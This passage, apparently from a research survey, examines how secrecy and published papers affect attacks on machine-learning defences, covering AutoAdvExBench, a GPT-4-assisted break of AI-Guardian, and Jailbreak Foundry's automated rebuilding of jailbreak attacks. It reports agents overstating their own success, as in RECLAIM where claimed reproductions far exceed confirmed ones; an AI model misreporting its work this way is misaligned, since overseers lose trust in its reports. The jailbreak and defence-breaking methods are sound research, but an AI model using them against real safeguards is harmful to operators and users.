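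The cost of finding out is also easy to spread. If identifying the preprocessing takes $E$ queries and each adversarial example then takes $Q$, the average cost of $n$ examples is

$$Q + \frac{E}{n}.$$

With illustrative values of $E = 500$ and $Q = 5{,}000$, secrecy adds 10% to the effort needed for the first example, but only 0.1% per example when spread over a hundred. It therefore deters a one-time attacker slightly more than a regular one, though the added effort is small for both.

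These results apply to common preprocessing, where the attacker can list the likely candidates. An unusual step may be harder to identify. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines a case closer to this, using Magika, a model that reads only certain bytes of each file. The researchers imagined a company that keeps the published design but secretly changes which bytes the model reads. Attacks prepared on the public model succeeded much less often against the private one.

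The protection held only while the attacker's changes stayed small. Once they exceeded the size used in training, nearly every attack succeeded, even though the attacker still didn't know which bytes the private model read. The attacker prepared everything on the public model, so the experiment didn't test whether queries to the private model would reveal its choice of bytes. The few hundred queries that Sitawarin and colleagues needed for images suggest that they might.

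### Replaceable keys and fixed designs

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security may depend on a secret key but not on a secret design. An operator can replace a leaked key the same day, but may need to build a new system if the design leaks.

Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a secret, that the defender can replace it and that queries don't reveal it, leave out a requirement that is easy to miss. Knowing the key has to matter to the attack. Its value to the defender is

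$$\Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{key known}] - \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{key secret}],$$

and this can be close to zero even when the key is random and nobody has leaked it. MagNet treats the weights of its reconstruction networks as private, but Carlini and Wagner's attack through substitute networks succeeded at least 99% of the time. At the amount of change they used, learning the real weights could have raised the success rate by one percentage point at most.

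The table compares secrets from several defences by whether the operator can replace them and what an attacker can do in the meantime.

| Secret | Can the operator replace it? | What an attacker can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers drawn for each input | Each input has new ones | Average over many draws, if the distribution is known |
| Weights of MagNet's private networks | Yes, by training new ones | Attack a set of substitutes |
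| Pattern planted by the honeypot defence | Yes, by retraining | Estimate its effect from ordinary attacks on the model |
| Cropping, resizing or compression | Only with settings that preserve clean accuracy | Often identify it with a few hundred queries |
| Choice of bytes that a file classifier reads | Yes, by retraining | Make larger changes |
| A guardrail's list of allowed intents | The wording, but hardly the substance | Guess much of it from what the agent does |

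Fresh random numbers are the only secret here that clearly meets both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a key. They can help against an attacker who can only query the model. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which adding a little random noise to the input hindered all the label-only attacks then available. But randomness doesn't always provide much security, because an attacker with the code and the weights can average it out, as Athalye and colleagues did against Xie's random resizing.

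Uber can quickly rewrite the list of allowed intents in Persona Guardrail because it stores the list separately from the software that runs the model. But the list describes what the agent is supposed to do, which customers also have to know, so an attacker can work out most of it by using the service. The test gave attackers the exact wording and didn't include an attacker who had made an informed guess at it, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from knowing the exact wording.

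A key may protect against one kind of attack and not another. A watermark's owner uses a key to detect the watermark. Outsiders can't reliably detect it without the key, but they may still be able to remove it. The beige-box contestants knew the published method but not its settings, which is roughly the situation Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. The winners still removed more than 96% of the watermarks.

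### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument for hiding an implementation is that it forces attackers to experiment on the live system, not that it makes attacks impossible. With the trained weights, an attacker can run PGD offline for a week and send one adversarial example that works. Without them, the attacker may need thousands of queries, many of them nearly identical. The operator sees every query and can limit their number, look for suspicious patterns and block accounts. Pal and colleagues log each decision their guardrail makes and update its lists as new attacks appear, so a method that works one month may fail the next.

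Secrecy also delays attackers. The winning defence in 2017 kept an average accuracy of 95.3% against attackers who couldn't see it. The organisers concluded that preprocessing and denoising defences fail against an attacker who is aware of them but "can be effective in practice" in the black-box case. The delay may be enough for a system that will be replaced within months.

Not every attacker has the skill or patience of a research team. Someone who reuses a fixed attack found online is similar to the unaware attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study, who succeeded 15.9% of the time against one agent protected by SnapGuard. If most real attacks are of this kind, hiding SnapGuard's threshold would prevent many of them, but none of these studies measured how common they are.

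Athalye and Carlini reject this way of judging a defence. They write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". An oblivious attacker, like the zero-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors, doesn't know that there is a defence. They argue that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. They add that many earlier defences already stop oblivious attackers, so a new one that does so achieves little. In their view, even a black-box attacker should know which defence is in use, and only its exact parameters may be kept private.

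The two positions are partly about different attackers. The contest's attackers didn't know which defence they faced and couldn't query it, while Athalye and Carlini consider an attacker who knows the method and is looking for a way past it. They also report from experience that defences which fail in a white-box setting tend to fail in a black-box one. The contest doesn't refute this, since its attackers had much less to work with than they would in Athalye and Carlini's black-box setting. It does show that a defence with no white-box robustness can score very well when attackers have neither information nor queries, and that such a score is a poor guide to how well the defence holds up once they have either.

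### How secrets get out

A fixed design has to stay hidden for as long as the system is in use. The denoiser's developers made its design public by publishing a paper and releasing the code, as researchers normally do. A company's design can leak through employees who leave or suppliers who see parts of the system. Persona Guardrail is meant partly to stop people from extracting an agent's confidential prompt, so its designers evidently expect people to try.

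Attackers can often infer implementation details without a leak. The watermark contestants inferred them from the images, and Sitawarin and colleagues from a classifier's answers. This was easier in both cases because engineers tend to choose from a few familiar methods. An attacker can also develop the attack on a stand-in and leave the protected system alone until the end, as in the 2017 contest and Zhang and colleagues' transfer experiment. This weakens the argument from monitoring, because the operator sees only the finished attack.

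Stand-ins have limits. The pages that transferred well had been developed against the same defence, and Magika's attackers needed larger changes when their copy read different bytes. Monitoring is most useful where the attacker can't build a good copy. That is more likely with an unusual private system than with one made of public models and standard preprocessing.

Patching a defence against a detected attack can cause false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the attacks' success rate fell to 0% on both agents. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the page-reading agent, compared with 1.1% before retraining. If an operator uses the time gained through secrecy to patch a defence this way, users may switch it off.

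Hiding the code can also obstruct people who would report a flaw more than those who would exploit it. Attackers can keep a working method to themselves, but an outside evaluator has to convince others that the failure is real, which is much harder without the implementation. For example, Persona Guardrail's reported false-block rate in production is below 1%, and its false-allow rate is below 2%. Outsiders can build a comparable classifier from the published method and intent lists, but they can't check those rates on the production system.

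## Do language models attack better when they are given the paper?

Researchers can measure how much a defence's paper helps a language model by having the same model attack the defence with and without the paper. This comparison is hard to make with a human evaluator, who can't forget the paper after reading it. In early experiments for AutoAdvExBench, their benchmark of how well language models break defences on their own, Carlini and colleagues found that access to the paper did not improve a model's attacks and sometimes made them worse.

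### How the benchmark works

AutoAdvExBench contains 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are research code for the 46 papers whose defences the researchers managed to run. There are more implementations than papers because some papers propose several defences and other people have re-implemented some of them. The other 24 come from a self-study course that Google published in 2020, in which Carlini and Kurakin rewrote defences from the literature to be as easy to analyse as possible.

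For each defence, the model can receive five things:

- the paper that describes the defence
- the source code
- a correct forward pass, meaning a program that runs the defended classifier on an image and returns its answer
- the bound on changes to each colour value, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST
- 1,000 images to attack

The model has to return altered versions of the 1,000 images that stay within the bound. It may use any method, and the rules set no limit on attempts, running time or cost. An attack counts as successful if

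$$\text{robust accuracy} < \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{clean accuracy}.$$

Carlini and colleagues prefer the robust accuracy of every defence to this single count, because the count ignores partial progress. They also report the average robust accuracy across defences, which is 85.8% for an attack that returns the images unchanged.

No attacker could score 100% on the research code, because some of the defences work. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) left Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with just over half of its clean accuracy, which the benchmark would record as a failed attack. None of the language models brought TRADES, AWP or MART, three later forms of adversarial training in the benchmark, below 57%.

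A successful attack doesn't prove that the published defence is weak either. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have chosen poor settings or simplified some defences to get so many of them running.

### Where the attacks stop

Carlini and colleagues put each defence's paper and source code into the prompts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 and asked for an attack. None of the models broke any defence, even with eight attempts. When the models could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, the best of them broke three defences. Coding agents designed to fix software bugs did little better, although the researchers presented each failed attack to them as a bug.

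The researchers then built an agent for this particular task. It can read and write files, run code and check whether it has finished a stage, and it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. It works through four stages, which follow the steps a human attacker would take:

1. Write a forward pass that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns a probability for each class.
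2. Make the forward pass differentiable, so that it yields a useful gradient. For a defence with a rounding step, this could mean using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
3. Run an attack that takes a single gradient step, to check that the gradient points towards adversarial examples.
4. Extend the single step to PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations each model got through at each stage, and the average robust accuracy at the end.

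| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these models on research code, broke 11 of the 51 defences. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had a working copy of the classifier to attack. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into array operations. For some randomised defences, the agent rejected a correct forward pass because the outputs did not match exactly.

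Nine more attempts ended at the second stage, nearly always because the defence contained a step with no obvious differentiable substitute. Another nine ended at the third stage because the gradient existed but was useless. In one case, the model had given the awkward step a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. The last two ended at PGD. Carlini and colleagues say that when a defence had masked gradients of this kind, the model never found the right fix. They also caution that success at the intermediate stages is partly a matter of judgement, since there is no objective test for whether a gradient is "useful".

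Results were uneven across the three releases of Sabre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% on the original version and from 87.9% to 18.6% on the third, but no model made progress against the second. Carlini had broken all three with very small changes to the code. The clean accuracies suggest that the three entries don't all use the same dataset, so the second may have been the hardest target.

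The ICML 2025 version of Carlini and colleagues' paper has higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching versions.

### What the researchers found about papers

Carlini and colleagues report the finding on paper access in one sentence of the paper's first version and offer an explanation in a footnote. They give no table and don't say which models they used, how many defences they tried, or how large the difference was. The abstract of the conference version doesn't mention the finding. They also put the logs of their runs online as *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which readers can filter by model, defence and outcome, but not by whether the model had the paper.

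Without numbers, "does not improve" could mean that the paper made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Suppose that a model breaks 11 of 51 defences on average, with and without the paper, and that researchers run it once each way. Chance alone makes the two counts differ, with a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{2 \times 51 \times \tfrac{11}{51} \times \tfrac{40}{51}} \approx 4.2 \text{ defences.}$$

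If giving the model the paper really raised the average from 11 to 14, a single pair of runs would often not show the increase. A small drop wouldn't be surprising either, so "sometimes reduces" may describe ordinary variation between runs. Repeated runs would reduce this uncertainty, but the researchers don't say whether they did any.

The experiment also concerns one particular comparison. The model already had the code and a working forward pass, so the quantity at issue was

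$$\Pr[\text{break} \mid \text{code and paper}] - \Pr[\text{break} \mid \text{code}].$$

A description-only evaluation depends instead on how likely an attacker is to break the defence with the paper but no code, which Carlini and colleagues did not test. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing it with their web agents, where a description without source code seemed to help attackers. The two results are compatible, because a description can help an attacker who has nothing else but add little for one who already has the code.

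Other researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences in the benchmark. Carlini and colleagues worried that the models might have seen these attacks in training, so they put the attack paper in the model's context. They report that the success rate "does not significantly improve", again without giving figures. They conclude that the models of the time weren't capable enough to make full use of such information.

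This is the more surprising of the two results. A defence paper describes a system and usually argues that it is robust, whereas an attack paper explains how to defeat it. A model that can't use an attack paper is unlikely to gain much from a defence paper.

### Why a paper might not help

Carlini and colleagues' explanation is that the model gets stuck early in the attack, before a description of the defence would be useful. The stage counts fit this explanation well for the weaker models. GPT-4o failed to produce a working forward pass for 39 of the 51 implementations, which is 85% of its failures, and the share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 80%. A paper rarely explains how to convert a particular Python function into array operations or which version of a library to install.

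The explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well, since half of its failures came later. At the second stage, a paper might help a lot, for example by showing that the identity function is a suitable substitute for a purifier in BPDA. An agent that reaches this stage and still gains nothing from the paper is failing for some other reason.

Early failures could hide a benefit from having the paper, as a rough calculation shows. Let $s$ be the share of defences on which the agent gets past the first stage, and suppose the paper raises its chance of success from there by $\Delta$. The overall success rate then rises by $s\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is ten percentage points, the paper would give GPT-4o about 1.2 extra breaks out of 51 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 3.1, both smaller than the chance variation between two single runs. If early failures did hide a benefit, the paper should help more as models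 get better at running other people's code.

In the same footnote, the researchers cite Tramèr and colleagues' argument that human attackers learn more from a defence's code than from a paper's imperfect description of it. They offer this as a parallel to what they saw in models, not as its cause. Tramèr and colleagues were comparing the two sources, and they read both, forming many of their first hypotheses from the papers.

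Still, an inaccurate description could plausibly make a paper less useful to an attacker. Verma and Swami's paper did not mention the unstable arithmetic in their error-correcting codes, and Hu and colleagues' paper did not mention the missing sign operator in their detector. The best agent in AutoAdvExBench reduced the accuracies of these defences only to 62.9% and 36.4%, far above what Tramèr and colleagues had reached. But both problems were visible in the code, which the agent had, so the omissions can't fully explain the agent's failure.

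The possible harm, if it is real, needs a separate explanation. One conjecture, which Carlini and colleagues do not make, is that the model overlooks details in the code because the paper adds many thousands of words to the context, most of them irrelevant to writing an attack. A related conjecture concerns the paper's claims. A paper on a defence usually explains why gradient attacks fail against it and describes an adaptive attack that also failed. A model that accepts this account may stop early or repeat the same weak attack.

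The benchmark offers only indirect support for either idea. Carlini and colleagues had o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work after every five actions and give advice. The advice lowered the success rate, so the defence paper is not the only extra text that failed to help. But the advice may have done harm because it was bad, not because it was distracting, since o3-mini was itself a poor attacker.

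The explanations predict different results in experiments that nobody seems to have run.

| Explanation | Who proposes it | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stalls before the description matters | Carlini and colleagues | The paper helps once someone supplies a differentiable forward pass |
| The paper describes the code imperfectly | Tramèr and colleagues, about human attackers | A corrected description helps more than the published one |
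| Length distracts the model | Conjecture | An unrelated paper of the same length does as much harm |
| The robustness claims persuade the model | Conjecture | Removing the claims and the failed attacks removes the harm |

### Readable code and research code

The gap in attack success between the teaching versions and the research code is much better documented than the effect of giving the model the paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions and 13% of the research implementations, though the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper gives counts of both six and nine out of 51 for the second figure. The course's defences come from the literature and differ from the originals mainly in how they are written, so Carlini and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of how much harder real systems are to attack than exercises. They note that the weakness in research code may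 be buried in a thousand unrelated lines.

If readability explains the gap, it also helps explain the finding on papers. An agent that fails mostly because the code is untidy would benefit more from cleaner code than from a prose description of the method. However, other differences between the two sets could account for part of the gap.

Old software is the clearest of these. Sixteen of the 51 research implementations use version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine learning library that changed substantially in version 2. No model broke any of these. In the logs, the models repeatedly call functions that don't exist in version 1 and spend most of their time on the resulting errors. Leaving these implementations out raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31%. Its rate on the teaching versions was 54%, so old software accounts for about a third of the gap for that model. It accounts for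 much less of the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate rises only to 26% even on the higher count.

The two sets also contain different defences, and researchers have not compared the same defence in both forms. The research set includes several kinds of adversarial training whose accuracy no attacker could bring below half of its clean value. Carlini and Kurakin wrote the course to teach people how to break defences, so they had reason to choose ones that can be broken.

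All the teaching versions come from one repository, while the research implementations come from 40, so an approach that works on one exercise may carry over to the next. The course has been public since 2020, so models may have seen it, and perhaps other people's solutions, during training. The 24 exercises may also not all be distinct. In the published results, 22 of them form eleven pairs with identical clean accuracy to three decimal places, which suggests that the course includes most of its defences twice.

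Readability alone does not easily explain the differences between Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke nearly twice as many research implementations as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the lower count, but it broke only 13 of the 24 teaching versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. If the two sets differed only in how easy the code was to read, a model that did better on the hard set should have done at least as well on the easy one. Claude Opus 4 later scored 79% on the teaching versions, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 75%, but broke more than twice the share of research code.

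Carlini and colleagues doubt that research code is representative of commercial software. Research code is messier and less documented, but it is also much shorter than a commercial program, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A model could find the commercial program easier to read but still have trouble locating the relevant part.

### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

Two years earlier, a weaker model had helped break a defence it knew only from a description. The defence, AI-Guardian by Zhu, Zhang and Chen, appeared in 2023 at the security conference that accepted Sabre a year later. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) explains that he planned the attack himself and had GPT-4 write all the code.

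AI-Guardian uses a public classifier $f$ and three secrets: a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, a pattern $Z$, and a permutation $P$ that shuffles the class labels. The system replaces the masked pixels of each image with the pattern, classifies the result and unshuffles the answer:

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M)\cdot Z, \qquad g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

The developer trains $f$ to give the right answer $y$ for an ordinary image and the shuffled answer $P(y)$ for an image with the pattern. An attacker who knows only $f$ can fool $f$, but the same image should not fool $g$. Under the defence's threat model, the attacker has the weights of $f$ and can query $g$ for its output scores.

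Carlini's attack recovers the secrets one at a time.

- **The mask.** The attacker queries $g$ with a black image and then with images that each have one white pixel. If a white pixel leaves the scores unchanged, the system is ignoring that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
- **The permutation.** Training has taught $f$ to switch from $y$ to $P(y)$ when part of the image changes, so that switch is easier to cause than any other. The attacker runs ten steps of PGD on $f$ for every pair of classes and takes the easiest target for each class. This needs no queries to $g$.
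- **The pattern.** The attacker searches for a $Z'$ that makes a home-made copy of the system give the same scores as $g$. There are at most 784 unknown values and each query returns ten scores, so about 78 queries are enough, and the attacker can reuse the ones from the first step.

Each step recovered its secret perfectly on 100 models that Carlini trained. With all three secrets, an attacker can run PGD on the whole system. On the AI-Guardian developers' own models, this produced the chosen wrong answer for 92% of images at a bound of 0.25. Carlini summarises the result as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% seems to be the share of images for which the attack did not produce the chosen answer, because accuracy fell to 0%. The developers acknowledged that the attack works.

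The paper was enough for Carlini to find the defence's weakness before he had the original code. He described the defence to GPT-4 in five short steps and asked it to write an implementation. On that copy, he and GPT-4 developed the mask recovery, the permutation recovery and a slow way of finding the pattern that needed hundreds of thousands of queries. After he received the original code, GPT-4 converted the trained weights to a different software library. The code and weights let Carlini confirm the weakness on the real system, and he went on to develop a faster method for finding the pattern.

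Carlini interpreted the paper for GPT-4, reducing it to the parts that mattered and leaving out its claims of robustness. He also decided which attack to try next, and several of his ideas failed. At one point he asked for code to recover the pattern before realising that he needed the permutation first. GPT-4's program did what he had asked, but his plan was wrong. An agent in AutoAdvExBench has to interpret the paper and choose which attacks to try itself.

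Carlini's account of GPT-4 fits this division of labour. GPT-4 had knowledge of the common attack algorithms, wrote each piece of code in under a minute and made almost no mistakes in routine parts such as training loops. Its errors came in the more complicated algorithms. When an instruction was unclear, it produced a program that did something else rather than a clarifying question, and it repeated mistakes he had already corrected. He was certain he could have written the attack faster by hand.

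AI-Guardian was an easy target, and Carlini says he chose it partly because it was obviously insecure. The AI-Guardian paper had reported that attacks rarely succeeded even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. The method also fits into five lines, and few purifiers or detectors are that simple to summarise. The successful attack is a reason to test summaries separately from full papers, but it is a single case directed by an expert, so it doesn't show that a short summary would help an agent working alone.

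### Are the results still current?

The finding on paper access dates from 2025 or earlier, and researchers do not appear to have repeated it with 2026 models. Claude Opus 4 overtook every model in the first version of the benchmark within months. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known security flaws in ordinary software into working exploits, two more recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved 157 and 120 tasks respectively, each within a two-hour limit and with standard protections switched off. These tasks don't involve defences for image classifiers, but they require an agent to get unfamiliar code running, which is where the 2025 agents most often failed.

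If Carlini and colleagues are right about why the paper didn't help, a model that gets past the early stages should benefit from it. Their finding could then be wrong for current systems even if it was accurate at the time. The distraction conjecture doesn't lead to a clear prediction, because newer models may handle long documents better but still treat the paper's claims as true.

Recent studies have varied other kinds of information or given every attacker a description of the defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection with an automated attacker that receives a written description of the defence and a summary of how it responded, including which actions it blocked. Measuring how much the description helps would require also testing an attacker that doesn't receive it.

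*AgentXploit* (2026) comes closer to the right design. It tests attacking systems on 72 security flaws in the code of AI agents. In one part, the system has to find and exploit a flaw with only the repository and the running program. In another, it also receives a specification of the flaw and only has to exploit it. The specification plays much the same role as the attack paper in AutoAdvExBench, and separating the tasks shows whether a system fails at finding the flaw or at exploiting it.

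The same approach would work affordably for defence papers. In 2025, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, so running an agent ten times with the paper and ten times without it on all 51 research implementations would cost between about $520 and $3,800. This would also reduce the chance variation in the comparison from about 4.2 defences to 1.3, small enough to detect a benefit of three or four defences.

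## How well do language models rebuild a method from its paper alone?

Agents in AutoAdvExBench had each defence's code from the start, so the benchmark could measure only what the paper added. An evaluator with only a description has to write the code before attacking the defence. Language models could write much of that code. Researchers have measured how well they do this, mostly on methods other than defences. In one study, agents rebuilt the same methods with and without the original code.

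### Jailbreak Foundry

The study concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. New jailbreaks appear faster than engineers can add them to a common test suite. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, describe a system that does this work with three language-model agents:

- The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification that lists the steps, prompts, settings and defaults.
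- The coder writes a program from the specification and tests it until it runs.
- The auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends it back if anything is missing or different.

If the authors have released working code, the agents read it to fill in details that the paper doesn't specify, but they don't run it. Each finished program uses a shared library that handles routine work such as sending requests to a model and recording the answers. On average, the library supplies 82.5% of an attack's code. The system took about 28 minutes per attack.

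Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the help of official code and 8 from the text alone. They ran each attack under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper and compared its success rate with the published one. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published figures. This average is small partly because positive and negative differences cancel out. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the sign, was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above it.

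A repair step also raised the average. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, another agent got one chance to fix it. This happened for six attacks and cut their mean shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Attacks that scored far above their published rates were not corrected. Without the repairs, the average over all 30 attacks would have been between one and two points below the published figures.

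The 8 attacks that the agents rebuilt from text alone averaged about 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 with code averaged about 2 points above. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was similar for the two groups, at roughly 5 and 6 points. The groups contain different attacks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having the code.

### The same attacks with and without code

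For five attacks that had official code, Fang and colleagues ran the system with and without the repository. The mean success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the repository, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. In the table, the text-only figures are the results with the repository minus the gain Fang and colleagues report for each attack.

| Attack | Original paper | Rebuilt from text alone | Rebuilt with the repository |
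|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |

The five individual gains average 20.8 points, slightly more than the 19.8 between the two reported means.

Access to the code raised the rebuilt attacks' success rate by 19.8 points. Filling gaps in the papers can explain the first 10.5 points, which brought the rate up to the original attacks' 77.0%. The other 9.3 points took the rebuilt attacks past the originals, so the code must also have helped in some way other than making the copies more faithful.

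For four of the five attacks, the version rebuilt from text alone came closer to the published rate than the version rebuilt with the repository. The code made these four attacks stronger, but their average distance from the published rate was 12.6 points with the repository and 6.3 from text alone. The exception was GTA, whose text-only version reached only about half the published rate. The repository closed that gap completely.

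According to Fang and colleagues, the repositories mostly settled low-level choices and did not add new mechanisms. The code supplied default settings, the order of steps, retry rules, and exact message formats. For SATA-ELP, it also supplied longer background text for the prompts and a strict output format. The gains were largest for attacks with a lot of supporting code around the central idea.

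Implementation details can raise a rebuilt method's result above the published one. Fang and colleagues attribute much of the rebuilt SATA-MLM's improvement to stronger retries, which reduced unusable answers. A program that retries after a malformed answer will succeed more often than one that gives up, even if both implement the same idea. Sabre's rounding step was a similar case.

Some of the excess may have nothing to do with the code. The companies that run the target models can change them, and Fang and colleagues sometimes had to use a different judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They also chose the five attacks partly because the rebuilt versions had improved most on the published results. SATA-MLM and SATA-ELP had the two largest improvements among all 30. Some attacks will have scored high with code by luck, so choosing attacks for those scores exaggerates both the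 excess over the papers and the benefit of the repository.

### From attacks to defences

Five attacks are a small sample, and one of them, GTA, accounts for nearly half of the total gain. The agents also read the original code but did not run it. An evaluator who can run it can give the original and the copy the same input and look for the first step where the results differ, so the experiment may understate how much working code helps.

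The attacks were also simpler to rebuild than many defences. Fang and colleagues covered text-based attacks that need no access to a model's weights or gradients. Rebuilding a defence for an image classifier often means training a network, which takes longer and depends on many more settings.

Mistakes are also easier to miss in a copy of a defence than in a copy of an attack. A faulty copy of an attack usually succeeds less often than the original, so the researcher has reason to suspect an error. But when a copy of a defence is faulty, it is often easier to break, which is the result the evaluator was hoping for, so they have less reason to look for a mistake. The repair step in Jailbreak Foundry would not help, because it starts only when an attack scores too low.

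### Rebuilding other machine learning papers

General benchmarks test a wider range of methods. The newest results come from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. *RECLAIM* fixed the target, tolerance and computing budget for each paper in advance, and grouped the papers by what the original authors had released. Four agents each attempted every paper once.

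| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 4 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest of the four agents overall, but Muse Spark 1.2 was the strongest on the papers without code. All four had their lowest success rates on those papers.

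The groups contain different papers, so the fall from 41% to 15% doesn't directly measure how much code helps. Authors who don't release code may also write less complete descriptions, or work on methods that are harder to reproduce. The first group also has trained weights, so the agent often doesn't need to train a model. Comparing the second and third groups is fairer, but each has 33 papers, and the difference between nine successes and four could be chance. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger models might do better.

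Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so computing power was not the main obstacle. The agents' most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, 38 of them on papers without code. Agents that rebuilt a method successfully checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using their budget on it. Carlini and Wagner checked their copy of defensive distillation the same way.

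Agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grading model, which examined logs and outputs, confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. An evaluator should therefore not rely on an agent's statement that its copy of a defence is faithful.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and barred them from using the authors' code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide each replication into small requirements, 8,316 in all, and scored the weighted share that an agent met. The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. o1 reached 24.4% with instructions that kept it working until the time limit. These scores include partial credit, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of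 papers reproduced in *RECLAIM*.

PaperBench gave agents each paper along with a list of clarifications from its authors, similar to the replies that made a large difference to Raff's success rate. Machine learning researchers with the same materials scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. Low scores therefore reflect the difficulty and length of the task as well as the limits of the models. Starace and colleagues also found that the authors' own repositories were often incomplete or contained bugs, so even these wouldn't be expected to score 100%.

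When Starace and colleagues graded only whether the code appeared to implement the method correctly, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full task. Part of the gap comes from experiments that the agents never ran successfully. But the two scores were only weakly correlated, so reading a replication's code is a poor substitute for running it and checking the results.

A copy can also run without errors and still be wrong. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that the best model solved 37.3% of the 212 tasks in ResearchCodeBench, which ask models to implement new machine learning methods. It gives a similar top score, 39%, for SciReplicate-Bench, which has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. On ResearchCodeBench, 58.6% of the errors were in programs that ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour. Such errors are harder for an evaluator to notice than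 a crash, and the robust accuracy they produce could be reported as the original defence's when it belongs to a different one.

Agents are much better at reproducing results when someone has already made sure the code runs. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun released code to recover known results. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results can be reproduced from their code, so it leaves out repositories that are hard to get running, like most of those Carlini and colleagues tried while building AutoAdvExBench.

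### What an unchecked copy is worth

*RECLAIM* gives a rough idea of how much breaking an agent-built copy of a defence would prove. Across all four agents, 13 of the 132 runs on papers without code reproduced the target. In another 15, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance, perhaps because of random variation. By this count, about 21% of the runs produced a faithful copy.

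The earlier formula for the weight of a break used $r$ for the probability that the copy is faithful. With $r = 0.21$ and the same illustrative values as before, $a = 0.5$ and $u = 0.8$, a break multiplies the odds that the defence is weak by

$$\frac{0.21 \times 0.5 + 0.79 \times 0.8}{0.79 \times 0.8} \approx 1.2.$$

At Raff's success rate of 63.5%, the factor was 2.1. Breaking an unchecked copy made by one of these agents would provide almost no evidence about the published defence. Nobody has measured $r$ for defences that language models rebuilt, and it could be much higher for a simple method. Checking the copy against the paper's results raises $r$ in either case, and agents could do much of that checking if instructed to.

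### Do the two findings conflict?

Fang and colleagues found that agents with the paper did much better when they also had the code. Carlini and colleagues tested a different part of the same comparison and found that agents with the code did no better when they also had the paper.

| What the agent had | AutoAdvExBench: breaking defences | Jailbreak Foundry: rebuilding attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Not tested | 66.5% mean success rate |
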